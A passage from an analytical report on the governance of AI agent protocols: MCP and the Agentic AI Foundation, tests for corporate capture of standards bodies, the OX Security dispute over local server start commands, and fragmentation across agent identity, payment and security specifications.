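The repair was only partial, because the maintainers kept the old method as a fallback to avoid cutting off applications and servers that supported no other way to register. A badly built server can therefore keep using this weaker method and still comply with the specification. Bucknall and colleagues expect such compromises to recur, and to have greater drawbacks as MCP grows.

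### Local servers and the OX Security dispute

Many MCP servers run on the user's computer, where an application starts them with a command. On 22 July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a rule for applications that install such servers with one click. Before running anything, the application MUST show the user the full command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for explicit approval.

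The maintainers accepted the proposal, and it is now Final. It is close to what the consumer group wants, since it makes a person's approval mandatory. It also had several advantages. Visual Studio Code and Cursor, two popular programming tools, already showed an approval dialog. The rule changed none of MCP's messages, and already installed servers kept working. According to the proposal's record, Delimarsky had no sponsor and no reference implementation, but the current procedure would require a sponsor and a prototype. The rule is narrow, because it covers the installation of a server and not what an agent does with it afterwards.

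The security company OX Security wanted stronger protection. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a personal security blog, OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 about the unchecked start commands in MCP's official software kits and disclosed them publicly in April. The post gives OX's count of 7,374 vulnerable public servers and an estimate of more than 200,000 exposed ones. Neither figure measures actual attacks.

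Anthropic replied that it believed "this design does represent a secure default". Tom's Hardware reported that the company called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two toolkits for building with AI models, took a similar view. LangChain's developers wrote that the author of an application is responsible for checking what goes into it. An update to MCP's security policy divides responsibility in the same way.

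A reasonable argument for that position is that the command is meant to start a program, and a software kit cannot determine whether the user chose the program or an attacker inserted it. The application can determine this more easily because it handled the installation. Delimarsky's rule had already put a duty on applications for this reason.

The argument for changing the protocol is that it would protect users even when an application's developer is careless. Thousands of developers build on the official kits, and some will forget a check that the kit leaves to them. Delimarsky's rule does not help if an attacker alters a server's settings after the user has approved its installation.

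The proposed fix, letting applications start only verified servers, would have created work for other people. Every developer of a local server would have had to publish a manifest, a file that describes the server and how to run it, and every application developer to enforce the check. Bucknall and colleagues note that coordinating such a change takes more effort as more people use MCP, so a refusal in 2026 also makes a later fix harder.

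The maintainers may soon have an easier opportunity to get a check added. Under the November 2026 roadmap, they plan to change how applications exchange messages with local servers, so that developers of software kits no longer have to maintain two systems. The plan does not cover the starting command, but if developers have to update this part of their products anyway, adding a check then would take less work than making a separate change.

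The dispute also followed a different route from the other cases. Under MCP's rules, people report vulnerabilities through a private advisory, and the recipients can decline a report without a recorded vote of the core maintainers. If the same content were submitted as a SEP and had a sponsor, the core maintainers would at least have to vote and publish their reasons.

### Which proposals get through

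The successful proposals let existing products keep working. Developers could ignore MCP Apps, the new registration method left the old one in place, and Delimarsky's rule applied only to new installations. By contrast, the manifest requirement would have disrupted every local server at once. The successful proposals also had working examples or relied on established techniques.

The sponsors' wishes could explain these outcomes, since OpenAI and Anthropic wanted MCP Apps and Anthropic opposed a change to how local servers start. The difference in how much work the proposals required could also explain them. Separating the two explanations would require comparing proposals that took about the same work but differed in whether large sponsors wanted them. The registration change is another reason for caution about crediting the sponsors, because it was a security improvement and it went through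 in months.

Three cases, or four with Delimarsky's rule, can't establish a pattern. They all come from one protocol, they attracted attention because something notable happened, and the maintainers decided most of them under rules that have since changed. The project's index, which gives a slightly broader view, lists 46 accepted proposals. Judging by the titles, at least six concern authorisation, while Delimarsky's is the only one whose main purpose is to make a person's approval compulsory. Perhaps the maintainers reject such proposals, or perhaps hardly anyone submits them. A researcher could find out by reading the closed pull requests, where sponsors have to record the reasons for each rejection.

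The consumer group can still use the cases to improve its draft. A rule that every application MUST let a person refuse every tool call would put many existing products in breach, and no test could check it. The group could instead propose that a server that has requested a person's confirmation MUST NOT act until it receives it. Servers that never request confirmation would be unaffected, a conformance test could check the others, and the group could build a prototype with MCP's existing confirmation feature. This rule would protect fewer people than the original idea, because developers could still choose whether their servers request confirmation.

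## Testing for capture by sponsors

If MCP's core maintainers rejected even the consumer group's narrower rule, that alone would not show that the companies employing them had blocked it. Maintainers also reject proposals because the design is poor or the change would make too much work for others. To show capture, the group would need evidence of what the companies wanted, how the decision came about and how it harmed users.

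### Four checks

| Check | Evidence for capture | Evidence against capture |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and money: who votes, and who pays? | A few firms hold most of the votes, and nobody else can get enough to outvote them | Users, researchers and smaller firms have enough votes to change results |
| Agenda: who decides what comes up, and who writes the first draft? | Proposals that the firms dislike wait longer or never reach a vote, whatever their quality | Outsiders' proposals reach a vote about as often as the firms' own |
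| Outcomes: do decisions depart from the technical evidence in the firms' favour? | The body refuses a measure that independent experts consider sound and affordable, and the firms benefit | The firms lose on matters they care about, or accept rules that cost them money |
| Exit: can people who disagree leave, or fork the project? | Anyone who leaves loses access to most users | Forks survive, or the threat of one changes decisions |

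Seats and dues are the easiest to count, but they can't prove or rule out capture by themselves. Most people who understand agent protocols work for companies that build agents, so a competent committee would include many of them even if no company tried to influence it. Their employers may also want what users want. For example, a firm that has to refund mistaken bookings has a good reason to support an approval step. A balanced committee can still be captured if its independent members have no time to read the drafts. Seats and dues show who could capture a process, and the other checks are needed to find out whether they have.

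Examining outcomes is the most informative check and the hardest to carry out, because someone has to establish what the technical evidence supported. Independent engineers could rate closed proposals on their benefit to users and the work they required, without knowing who wrote them or what happened to them. Other researchers would separately judge whether the Platinum companies stood to gain or lose from each one.

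Suppose 40 proposals get similar ratings, and 20 would help the sponsoring companies while the other 20 would hurt them. If the maintainers accepted 14 of the helpful proposals and 13 of the harmful ones, the companies' interests made little difference. If they accepted 14 of the helpful ones and only 4 of the harmful ones, capture would be a likely explanation. MCP's index lists only 46 accepted proposals, so a study of it would be small. Even similar acceptance rates could mislead if people had stopped submitting proposals they expected to be rejected, so the study would also need to check what gets proposed.

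### Why firms donate projects

Judging whether a decision favoured the sponsors requires some idea of what they want. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. Osborne read the companies' pitches and blog posts, surveyed the maintainers of 16 of the projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees. Four of the companies' motives for donating are especially relevant here.

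- Adoption: 88% of the respondents called wider adoption important, and 63% said the same of influencing industry standards. The foundations' executive director told Osborne that every donor wants its project to become the de facto choice for its function.
- Shared cost: All 16 respondents wanted new contributors. One described donation as a trade in which a company gives up full control and hopes that a community will help it reach its own goals.
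- Weakening a rival's control: Companies hesitate to contribute to a competitor's project, so a donated project can attract support that a rival's in-house project cannot. One maintainer thought that Meta had donated PyTorch "to destroy TensorFlow", Google's competing library.
- Reputation: 75% hoped that the foundation's name would make their company more credible. This was especially important to start-ups and to companies not yet known for AI.

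The remark about TensorFlow is speculation by someone who worked on a different project, since none of PyTorch's maintainers answered the questionnaire. With 16 respondents, each answer changes a percentage by about six points. The paper discloses that Osborne was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation. Still, the answers fit earlier research. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) also concludes that companies take part mainly for economic reasons.

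Not every donation is part of a corporate strategy, though. Managers made the decision in 44% of Osborne's cases, but developers pushed for it in 38%. One developer donated a project so that it would survive after they left the company.

Sponsors with these motives will not necessarily oppose all oversight. A company that wants the widest adoption will probably resist a rule that slows connecting a tool, such as compulsory approval. One that wants to share costs will favour features its own products need. Concern for reputation may lead sponsors to support safeguards, because a widely reported accident with an agent would embarrass everyone whose name is on the protocol. A pattern of accepting inexpensive safeguards that look good, while refusing equally sound ones that slow adoption, would therefore be better evidence of capture than a single rejection.

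### PyTorch after Meta gave up control

PyTorch's move to a foundation shows how companies respond when a rival gives up control of a project they use. Meta handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. PyTorch was already open source, so the move changed who could decide its future but not who could use or change it. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) uses this to separate the effect of control from the effect of free access.

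Yue and Nagle collected the monthly code contributions of 4,138 people from April 2020 to September 2023. These included 1,402 Meta employees and 569 employees of other companies, and most of the rest had no known employer. They then compared changes in company employees' activity with changes in unaffiliated contributors' activity over the same months. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period, because a few companies already knew of the plan.

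The share of contributors from other companies who were active in a given month rose from about 11% before the transition to about 15% after the announcement. That rise of 3.9 percentage points was 3.1 points larger than the change among unaffiliated contributors. The estimate for the transition is statistically significant, but the one for the months after the announcement is not. Meta's employees became more active during the transition and then much less active, which left PyTorch with only a very small net increase in participation.

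The increase came from chip makers. A company such as AMD has to write code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and Meta could have made that work worthless by dropping support for them. Economists call this risk hold-up. Cloud providers and app developers did not contribute more. They depend only on PyTorch's general interface, which was unlikely to change much. Yue and Nagle found the same difference when they also compared against contributors to TensorFlow, which stayed with Google. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, but the paper states that the foundation had no role in the analysis.

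If agent protocols follow this pattern, a donation will mainly attract companies whose products would break if the protocol changed. It will do less to attract companies that only use agents, such as the travel manager's employer, even though they are the ones that have to supervise the agents.

PyTorch also shows the limits of counting board seats. Its new board included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, so Meta no longer controlled strategy alone. But as of July 2024, almost two years after the move, only Meta employees could give final approval to a code change, because Meta ran its own products directly from PyTorch's latest code. According to Yue and Nagle, PyTorch's leaders were apologetic about this but had not changed it.

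### Dominance in OpenStack and commercial entry

A foundation doesn't necessarily prevent a single company from dominating a project. OpenStack, a large collection of open-source software for running cloud services, has had a foundation and many corporate contributors for years. *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022) found that in over 73% of OpenStack's repositories (the separate stores of code for its parts), one company dominated at some point. In each version, about a quarter of the companies dominated at least one repository. Dominated projects were less likely to survive.

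Dominance may not have caused those failures. One of the five patterns in the study is "last remaining", in which a company dominates because the others have left, so a project that is already dying would look dominated. But dominance could also cause failure, since a project that depends on one company is fragile. Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, warn that companies may try to steer a project for profit, or withdraw all their employees from it to cut their losses. If a company withdrew its staff from MCP, the project could lose several of the eight people who vote on the specification.

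Other evidence is more favourable to companies. Haese and Peukert, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, examined 13,740 open-source AI repositories on GitHub before and after a new company began contributing. Contributions from outsiders rose and stayed higher over the following year, in both community projects and company-led ones. The repositories' owners also contributed more. Haese and Peukert found a similar pattern when Microsoft built its Edge browser on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code. New contributors arrived, and vulnerability reports and fixes increased sharply.

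This is good evidence that companies don't always crowd out everyone else, but weaker evidence that they cause growth, because a company may join a project that is already about to grow. A project can also gain hundreds of contributors while the same few people continue to make the decisions. Haese and Peukert similarly argue that access to the code does not guarantee influence over a project's direction. They want policymakers to ask who maintains the shared code and who decides which features get in.

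### The charges against the AAIF

Bucknall and colleagues make the strongest published case against the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). They argue that many design choices that may each seem minor together give authority to a few companies and their employees. Their examples include the Platinum cap, the start-up vetoes and the lifetime posts of MCP's lead maintainers. They connect this to a wider criticism that AI companies use openness to set standards on their own terms while benefiting from other people's free labour.

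Bucknall and colleagues raise the possibility that MCP's leaders could refuse important functionality, including security measures, because it does not suit their employers, though they do not allege abuse. Evidence of such refusals would fall under the outcomes check.

The AAIF does badly on seats and money, since the same eight companies have nearly all the votes. Their employees also largely control the agenda through their roles as core maintainers of MCP, who set the roadmap. But the roadmap is public, and the maintainers have to give reasons when they reject a proposal, so outsiders can look for bias.

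Leaving a protocol by forking it is difficult because the fork is nearly useless until the makers of agents and tools support it, and most of the big ones already support MCP. By contrast, a company can use a forked search engine even if nobody else adopts it. When the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch changed its licence in 2021, others built their own versions, as Haese and Peukert recount. Bucknall and colleagues add that telling critics to fork assumes that only contributors have a legitimate interest. A traveller whose agent buys the wrong ticket also has an interest in how the protocol works, but has no way to fork it.

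The evidence on outcomes is thin and mixed. Anthropic's refusal to change how local servers start spared it and other companies work, but the refusal did not clearly go against the technical evidence, because both sides of the OX Security dispute had reasonable arguments. The maintainers' acceptance of Delimarsky's rule on installing local servers counts slightly in their favour, because the rule binds their employers' products. It would count for more if Microsoft's product had not already complied.

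### Whether the AAIF is a trade bloc

Some critics go further and call the AAIF a trade bloc of US firms. All eight Platinum members are American, and the cap prevents a foreign company from joining them. But a trade bloc favors its members over outsiders, so the charge requires evidence that the foundation excludes foreign companies or decides against them.

The Agentic AI Foundation's membership is evidence against exclusion. In February 2026 it announced Huawei, a Chinese company on a US export blacklist since 2019, as a Gold member. Hitachi of Japan also joined as a Gold member, and the French AI company Mistral as a Silver member. In October the foundation added Ant Group, another Chinese company, and the Gates Foundation, a philanthropy. Companies can also use MCP without joining.

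Alibaba's OpenSandbox is better evidence than any of these memberships, since the Platinum companies give up nothing by accepting a member's dues. Most of their representatives on the Technical Committee had to vote to admit the project, and none of the three companies with a veto could use it. Several of those companies have their own products that do the same job as OpenSandbox, so the decision favoured a Chinese competitor, although it is only one decision.

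None of these newcomers holds a Platinum seat, so they cannot outvote the founders. Red Hat, ServiceNow and JPMorgan Chase are American, but they are also Gold members and cannot outvote the founders either. The main division in the AAIF is between the eight founders and everyone else, and it has little to do with nationality. It would be more accurate to accuse the founders of being a cartel than a trade bloc, though that too would require proof that they had acted together against the others. The charge of national bias would become stronger if the committee began to reject foreign projects that met its published criteria, or if MCP began to require a service that only American companies could supply.

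### Industry seats on the European AI committee

Formal standards bodies also have many members from industry, despite their rules on balance. The European Commission asked two official bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the EU's AI Act, which they are doing through a joint committee called JTC 21. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of the committee's members.

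| Background | Members identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the JTC 21 members the group identified. It found most of the names on LinkedIn, because JTC 21 publishes no list of members. The Commission put the total membership at more than 200, so the shares are approximate. They also count people, whereas national delegations cast the votes. A company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make the same point in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

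The committee's dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, is a rare case where an outcome can be examined. According to a member who spoke to the group, large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and also edited the corresponding European work. But the standard covered an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. It also defined risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission confirmed this mismatch. Under the international definition, companies could have weighed harm to people's rights against their own profit.

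JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. An industry majority therefore failed to impose a text that the technical and legal evidence counted against, even though one of its members led the drafting. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees thought companies wanted the delay. The standard's early start also shaped the agenda. As Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the group, those who already have an internal policy can frame the discussion when drafting begins.

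The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman that the process lacked transparency and balance. In its reply, the European Commission (2026) defended its supervision, explaining that seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote and that it reviews each finished standard before companies can rely on it to show compliance with the Act. It also acknowledged that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but that decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether companies dominate the committee.

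The AAIF compares well with JTC 21 on transparency, because it publishes the names and employers of its board and committee members. But no public authority checks MCP's specification before companies adopt it. If the core maintainers made a mistake like the one in ISO/IEC 42001, they would have to correct it themselves.

### Authorship at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the usual model of an open standards body. It has no corporate members, and everyone takes part as an individual. But Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis that found the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts from 2010 to 2019. Companies can employ people full-time to take part "as individuals", and employees of a handful of companies have written many important protocols. Critics have also accused the IETF of a confrontational style that drives away non-profits.

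For volunteer work, it is not extreme for a tenth of the authors to write a third of the drafts, and a draft becomes a standard only after a working group reaches rough consensus on it. Even so, the figures show that companies keep a great deal of influence over the agenda when corporate seats are abolished. Like the IETF, MCP assigns roles to people rather than to their employers. Unlike MCP, the IETF has leaders with fixed terms, and a randomly chosen group of contributors can remove them.

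### The 2017 vote on copy protection

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's main standards, provides the strongest evidence of capture among these older bodies. In 2017 it was about to publish Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for browsers to play copy-protected video. The standard's editors worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix. It raised a legal problem because the United States and some other countries forbid breaking copy protection, and security researchers who look for flaws in it can face lawsuits or prosecution.

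The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, proposed a compromise in which the standard would go ahead but W3C members would promise not to use these laws against people doing legitimate research. W3C's leadership decided to publish the standard without the promise. EFF appealed, and in September the members voted 108 to 57 to publish, with 20 abstentions. EFF then resigned from W3C.

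Technical objections can't easily explain this refusal, because the promise would not have changed how any browser played video. It would have taken a legal power away from companies that sell or distribute copy-protected products and let researchers look for flaws in software that millions of people run. The refusal therefore comes close to meeting the outcomes check. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director, argued that copy-protected video would be on the web anyway and that a standard interface was safer than the old plug-ins. This is a reasonable defence of the standard, but it does not explain why researchers had to go without legal protection. W3C also pointed out that its members had reached no consensus on the promise, but requiring consensus let the companies that benefited from the law block the promise.

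Resigning gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation no leverage, since the largest browsers already supported the standard. An agent protocol could produce a similar dispute if, for example, researchers asked the AAIF's members to promise not to sue them for testing how commercial agents handle approvals. The promise would require no change to MCP, and the members' answer would be a good test of their intentions.

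### The case for a small group

The best reply to all these charges is that a small group can impose security quickly. Many protections have little value to the first company that adopts them, because they work only when others adopt them too. A few companies that control the main products can change the defaults, while a large, representative body may spend years negotiating who goes first.

The web's move to encryption partly supports this. Bucknall and colleagues note that half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default in 2017, almost two decades after the technology was ready. Browser warnings helped to change that, and only a few companies make browsers. The AAIF's Platinum members are in a similar position, since they include the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. If they agreed that a server must wait for any confirmation it requests before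 acting, most users would soon have that protection.

But the same power lets the companies refuse a safety measure. Browser warnings also worked alongside free certificates from a non-profit project and a US government rule for federal websites, so concentrated power only partly explains their success. Speed is useful only if the group wants the measure. MCP's maintainers replaced the weak client registration method within months, which supports the reply. It is less convincing for approval and interruption, which mostly benefit users and may lose the companies some convenience or sales.

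### Which evidence would settle it

Political theory has a useful way to separate the complaint about votes from the defence based on results. Bucknall and colleagues borrow it from Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, who developed it to analyse the European Union. It divides legitimacy into three kinds:

- Input legitimacy: the people affected have a say in the decisions.
- Process legitimacy, which Schmidt calls "throughput": decision-makers work openly, give reasons and answer for what they do.
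- Output legitimacy: the decisions serve the people affected.

The AAIF's input legitimacy is weak at the top, although anyone can contribute to MCP. Its process is fairly open, but the community has few ways to hold the leaders to account. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge its output, and the small-group reply depends entirely on that output. Anyone who makes this reply accepts that outsiders have few votes and claims that the results make up for it.

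A standards body's procedures can be more or less legitimate than its results. W3C held a formal appeal and a recorded vote, and still left researchers without protection. JTC 21 keeps its membership confidential, but it resisted a text that would have weakened the law. So the AAIF's procedures alone cannot prove whether it serves users.

Three kinds of record would help to test for capture. The blind comparison of accepted and rejected proposals would show whether the companies' interests predict the result when benefit and workload are equal. Comparing how long maintainers take to fix serious flaws after they are reported with the IETF's record on similar flaws would test the claim about speed. The strongest evidence would come from decisions on oversight rules that would make the Platinum companies lose money or users. If the maintainers adopted several of these rules on good technical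 evidence, the charge of capture would be hard to defend. If they repeatedly rejected such rules while accepting equally demanding changes that the companies wanted, the small-group reply would not explain the rejections.

The process would matter even if the results were good, because, as Schmidt argues, people trust decisions less when they can't hold the process to account. If the core maintainers rejected the consumer group's rule for sound engineering reasons, the group would have to take their word for it, because everyone who voted works for a company with an interest in the outcome.

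## Testing for fragmentation

If MCP's maintainers rejected the consumer group's rule, the group could publish a separate protocol for approvals and persuade a few airlines to adopt it. This would bypass a captured process, but travellers whose agents supported only MCP's own confirmation feature couldn't send those airlines an approval their systems could read. Whether a rival specification helps or harms oversight depends on what it fragments.

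### Kinds of fragmentation and their signs

| Kind | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rival specifications for one job | Developers have to build the same function twice, or use a translator, to reach all their partners | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and Google's A2A in mid-2025 |
| Diverging versions or options of one specification | Two products both follow the specification but can't complete a task together | An agent built for an early version of A2A and one built for version 1.0 |
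| Separate national or regional stacks | The maker of an agent has to build a different version for each country or region | A hypothetical Chinese assistant that cannot exchange tasks with European agents |

One test for fragmentation is whether a developer who adopts one specification still needs the other. This is better than counting specifications, because two of them may do different jobs. A trip-booking agent needs MCP to reach the mailbox and A2A to reach the hotel's agent, so the two are mostly complementary. But the boundary is not sharp. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes example agents for buying and selling ads, built by the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, that use MCP as their main route and A2A only for conversational queries. In those agents, MCP seems to be doing some of A2A's job.

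### The protocols that joined forces

IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation the same month. A2A joined the foundation in June, and for about two months the foundation hosted two protocols for communication between agents. Placing protocols under one foundation therefore does not by itself prevent duplication.

The ACP and A2A teams announced their merger on 29 August. Blair and Segal (2025), in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, write that IBM's team saw the similarity between the projects as soon as A2A appeared. Blair works for IBM and Segal for Google, so both had reason to present the merger favorably, but later events support their account. Besen and Gutowska, in *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?*, an IBM explainer, report that the ACP team was winding down development, contributing its technology to A2A and directing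 users to migration instructions. ACP had been independent for only about five months, and A2A's first stable version was still half a year away, so IBM's engineers could still influence the design and few companies had existing products to convert.

The AAIF accepted A2A at the Growth phase in August 2026. This was a different kind of consolidation, because it brought A2A into the same foundation as MCP without merging their specifications. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the two as separate layers. Each still has its own way of pausing for a person's decision, so a developer who uses both protocols has to connect the two mechanisms.

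### OpenTelemetry and the pain of merging

OpenTelemetry, the format that MCP's developers now recommend for logs, came from an earlier merger of two rival open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. Both offered ways to do distributed tracing, which links the records of the many small programs that may handle a single online purchase. The Register's *Team OpenCensus or OpenTracing?* (2019) compares tracing to a transaction log that covers all of those programs. Before the merger, anyone writing a database library had to choose one project or write the same reporting code twice.

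The projects announced a merger in the spring of 2019. OpenCensus said the announcement followed many months of planning, discussion and prototyping, and that the first governance committee had representatives from Google, Lightstep, Microsoft and Uber. CNCF's *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far* (2019) sets out a plan for software bridges that would let programs written for either old project work with OpenTelemetry. Both old projects would become read-only before the end of 2019, so that nobody had to develop three systems at once.

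OpenTelemetry's *Sunsetting OpenCensus* (2023) gives 31 July 2023 as the date for archiving OpenCensus's code, more than three and a half years after the original deadline. The Python version was to be archived later.

Surtani, the AAIF's chief technology officer, blames the pain of this merger on governance, not technology. The long negotiations beforehand and the careful division of committee seats among companies fit that claim. The delay afterwards fits it less well, because building the replacement software was technical work. In its notice, OpenTelemetry justified the shutdown on the grounds that the new software could finally do everything OpenCensus did, in most programming languages. Surtani offers no evidence beyond this example, and has a new admission phase to defend. A fairer reading is that governance made the merger hard to agree on and engineering work delayed its completion.

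The bridges may be the more useful part of the precedent for agent protocols. They let old and new records coexist for four years, so companies could keep tracing their systems while they switched.

### Versions and options that no longer match

A single specification can also split. A2A's version 1.0 changed the format of its messages, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* warns developers that this affects every program that reads them. For example, the state of a task in progress changed from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Suppose a hotel's agent uses the new format to report that it has paused for the traveller's approval. An older application that looks for the old label may not recognise the pause or show the traveller the request.

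A2A guards against this by having the requesting agent state its version with each request. An agent that does not support that version returns an error. An error is much better for oversight than a misreading, because someone can see that the connection has failed. This defence only works if developers implement it, and new versions keep appearing. Rijo reports that version 1.1 was already a release candidate in November 2026.

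A2A also offers three formats, called bindings, for sending the same request. If the traveller's agent supports only one binding and the hotel's agent supports only another, they can't communicate even though both follow A2A. Each agent's card lists the bindings it supports, so the requesting agent can at least discover the mismatch before it sends anything.

Optional features have a similar effect, and each one doubles the number of possible combinations. A protocol with five optional extensions has 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of features. MCP has this problem too, because its July 2026 version made breaking changes and moved more functions into extensions. A buyer can no longer tell from "supports MCP" whether a product can carry a particular approval. The buyer needs to know which version and extensions it supports, and ideally to test it with the product it will connect to.

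### Rival schemes for agent identity

Before an airline sells a ticket to an agent, it may want to know which company runs the agent, which customer the agent is acting for and what that customer has allowed. MCP and A2A each cover part of this. None of the ten entries on the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page is a dedicated identity protocol, and several groups elsewhere are trying to supply one.

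| Scheme | What it identifies | Home and backers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service (ANS) | An agent, by tying its name to an internet domain | Linux Foundation project since November 2026, with 11 supporting organisations |
| AGNTCY | Agents from different makers, as part of a larger system for directories, messaging and monitoring | Linux Foundation project since July 2025; Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat |
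| MCP-I, now apparently KYA-OS | An agent, the user behind it and what the user has allowed | Decentralized Identity Foundation; Vouched, an identity company, wrote it |
| Cross App Access | An agent that works across a company's applications | Okta, which sells login systems |

ANS reuses the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, and the certificates that browsers check when they connect to websites. A hotel chain could publish its booking agent under its own domain, and a traveller's agent could verify that the chain controls it. According to the Linux Foundation, the specification consists of seven documents, which also cover a public log of registrations and monitoring for unauthorised changes. Verification proves little more than control of a domain, so a fraudster could still register one that looks like the hotel's. The topics listed by the foundation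 also don't include the customer an agent is acting for.

AGNTCY, which Cisco released as open source in March 2025, has a wider purpose. The Linux Foundation (2025) presents it as infrastructure for discovery, identity, messaging and observability. A2A's specification does not define a standard way to query a registry of agents, so projects such as AGNTCY can supply one.

MCP-I deals with the customer. Two Vouched employees, Rosalyn Curato and Dylan Hobbs, explained it at a meeting recorded in W3C Credentials Community Group's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). Hobbs demonstrated a shop with one tool for browsing and another for checking out:

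1. The agent searched for a hammer, and the browsing tool answered at once.
2. The agent tried to buy the hammer. The server blocked the call and returned a link.
3. The link opened a page that showed the user which agent was asking, for which tool and with what access.
4. The user approved, and the system issued a signed credential that named the agent, the user, the permitted actions and a time limit.
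5. The agent repeated the call with the credential, and the order went through.

Every call also produced a signed proof, and together the proofs form an audit trail. MCP's ordinary authorisation checks the connection to a server, whereas this scheme can check each tool separately. It combines identity, permission, approval and record in one mechanism, which is more than either MCP or A2A requires. However, the scheme's own makers ran the demonstration, and it does not show how many merchants would accept the extra step.

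At the meeting, Curato said Vouched was looking for a new name with the Linux Foundation, the AAIF and the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Trusted AI Agents Working Group* page now lists KYA-OS, a project that provides delegation, proofs and cryptographic identity for MCP. Hobbs had used the phrase "know your agent", so KYA-OS is very probably the renamed proposal.

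### The work at W3C and the IETF

W3C supplies some of the parts for these schemes. MCP-I uses W3C's decentralised identifiers, which let someone prove control of an identity without a central registry, and its verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that others can check. But systems that share these parts can still differ in how a user authorises an agent. Manu Sporny, a participant in the W3C Credentials Community Group, pointed out that MCP-I handles this delegation differently from the approach the group had been considering, and proposed that the two sides work together.

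Another W3C group offers an example of trying to prevent a rivalry between specifications. It works on agent memory (the information an agent stores between tasks) and on moving that memory between products. It relies on a draft protocol, submitted to the IETF's publication system, that includes a way to tie stored memories to a cryptographic identity. In *For review* (Jackson, 2026), the group's chair proposed a charter under which the group would write use cases, profiles and conformance tests, and would not publish a competing specification while the draft is under consideration.

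This is a sensible division of labour, but the number of bodies involved can make support look broader than it is. The SAIHM Project convenes the group, and the draft carries the project's name. The draft is an independent submission, which does not require the IETF community's agreement, and a W3C community group cannot issue W3C standards. Jackson also describes the AAIF as hosting the reference implementation, yet no memory protocol appears among the AAIF's ten projects. Readers who see all three organisations named might conclude that they had endorsed one approach, when a single project had used each organisation's open processes.

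### Whether the identity schemes can be combined

Some of these projects can work together. AGNTCY's directory already supports checking ANS identities, according to the Linux Foundation. A separate search tool for ANS follows another specification, Agentic Resource Discovery, and passes its conformance tests for registries. In the trip-booking example, ANS could show that an agent belongs to the hotel chain, while a KYA-OS credential could show that the traveller has let their own agent book a room. A hotel could use both, since they verify different things.

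Delegation systems are harder to combine. KYA-OS, the W3C group's earlier work, AGNTCY's permission system and MCP's scopes can all express what a user has allowed. If the traveller's limit is "one return flight, up to €500", a translator between two of these systems must carry over the number of flights, the maximum price and the permission's expiry date. If the receiving system has no field for one of these, the translator must either reject the request or drop that limit.

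The projects share some backers, which may reduce fragmentation. Google Cloud, for example, backs AGNTCY and donated A2A, so its engineers have reason to make the two work together. But a company can also belong to several projects without committing to any of them. The number of supporters is weak evidence of which scheme airlines and hotels will accept. A count of merchants that check each kind of credential would be much better.

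### Payment protocols

Payment protocols are similarly divided. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). As the Agentic AI Foundation describes it, a shopping agent and a merchant's agent use A2A to discuss products and prices, and AP2 provides the authorisation to pay. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released a different design, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. It has the same initials, ACP, as IBM's abandoned protocol.

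The two designs partly overlap. One concentrates on proving that the user authorised a payment, and the other on the checkout between an agent and a merchant. A shop can support both, just as it can accept several brands of card, but the difference is riskier for the traveller. If one protocol records the limit on a purchase and the other records only that a purchase took place, the traveller's evidence in a dispute depends on which protocol the shop chose.

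### The groups that claim agent security

At least five groups now publish guidance, tools or specifications for securing agents.

| Group | Where it sits | Work on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Linux Foundation, since September 2026 | Open security tools and a proposed exchange for incident reports |
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | OASIS, a standards consortium | Principles for agentic systems |
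| AI/ML Security Working Group | Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation | SAFE-MCP, a framework for analysing MCP's security |
| CSAI Foundation | Linked to the Cloud Security Alliance | A specification for managing agents' actions as they run |
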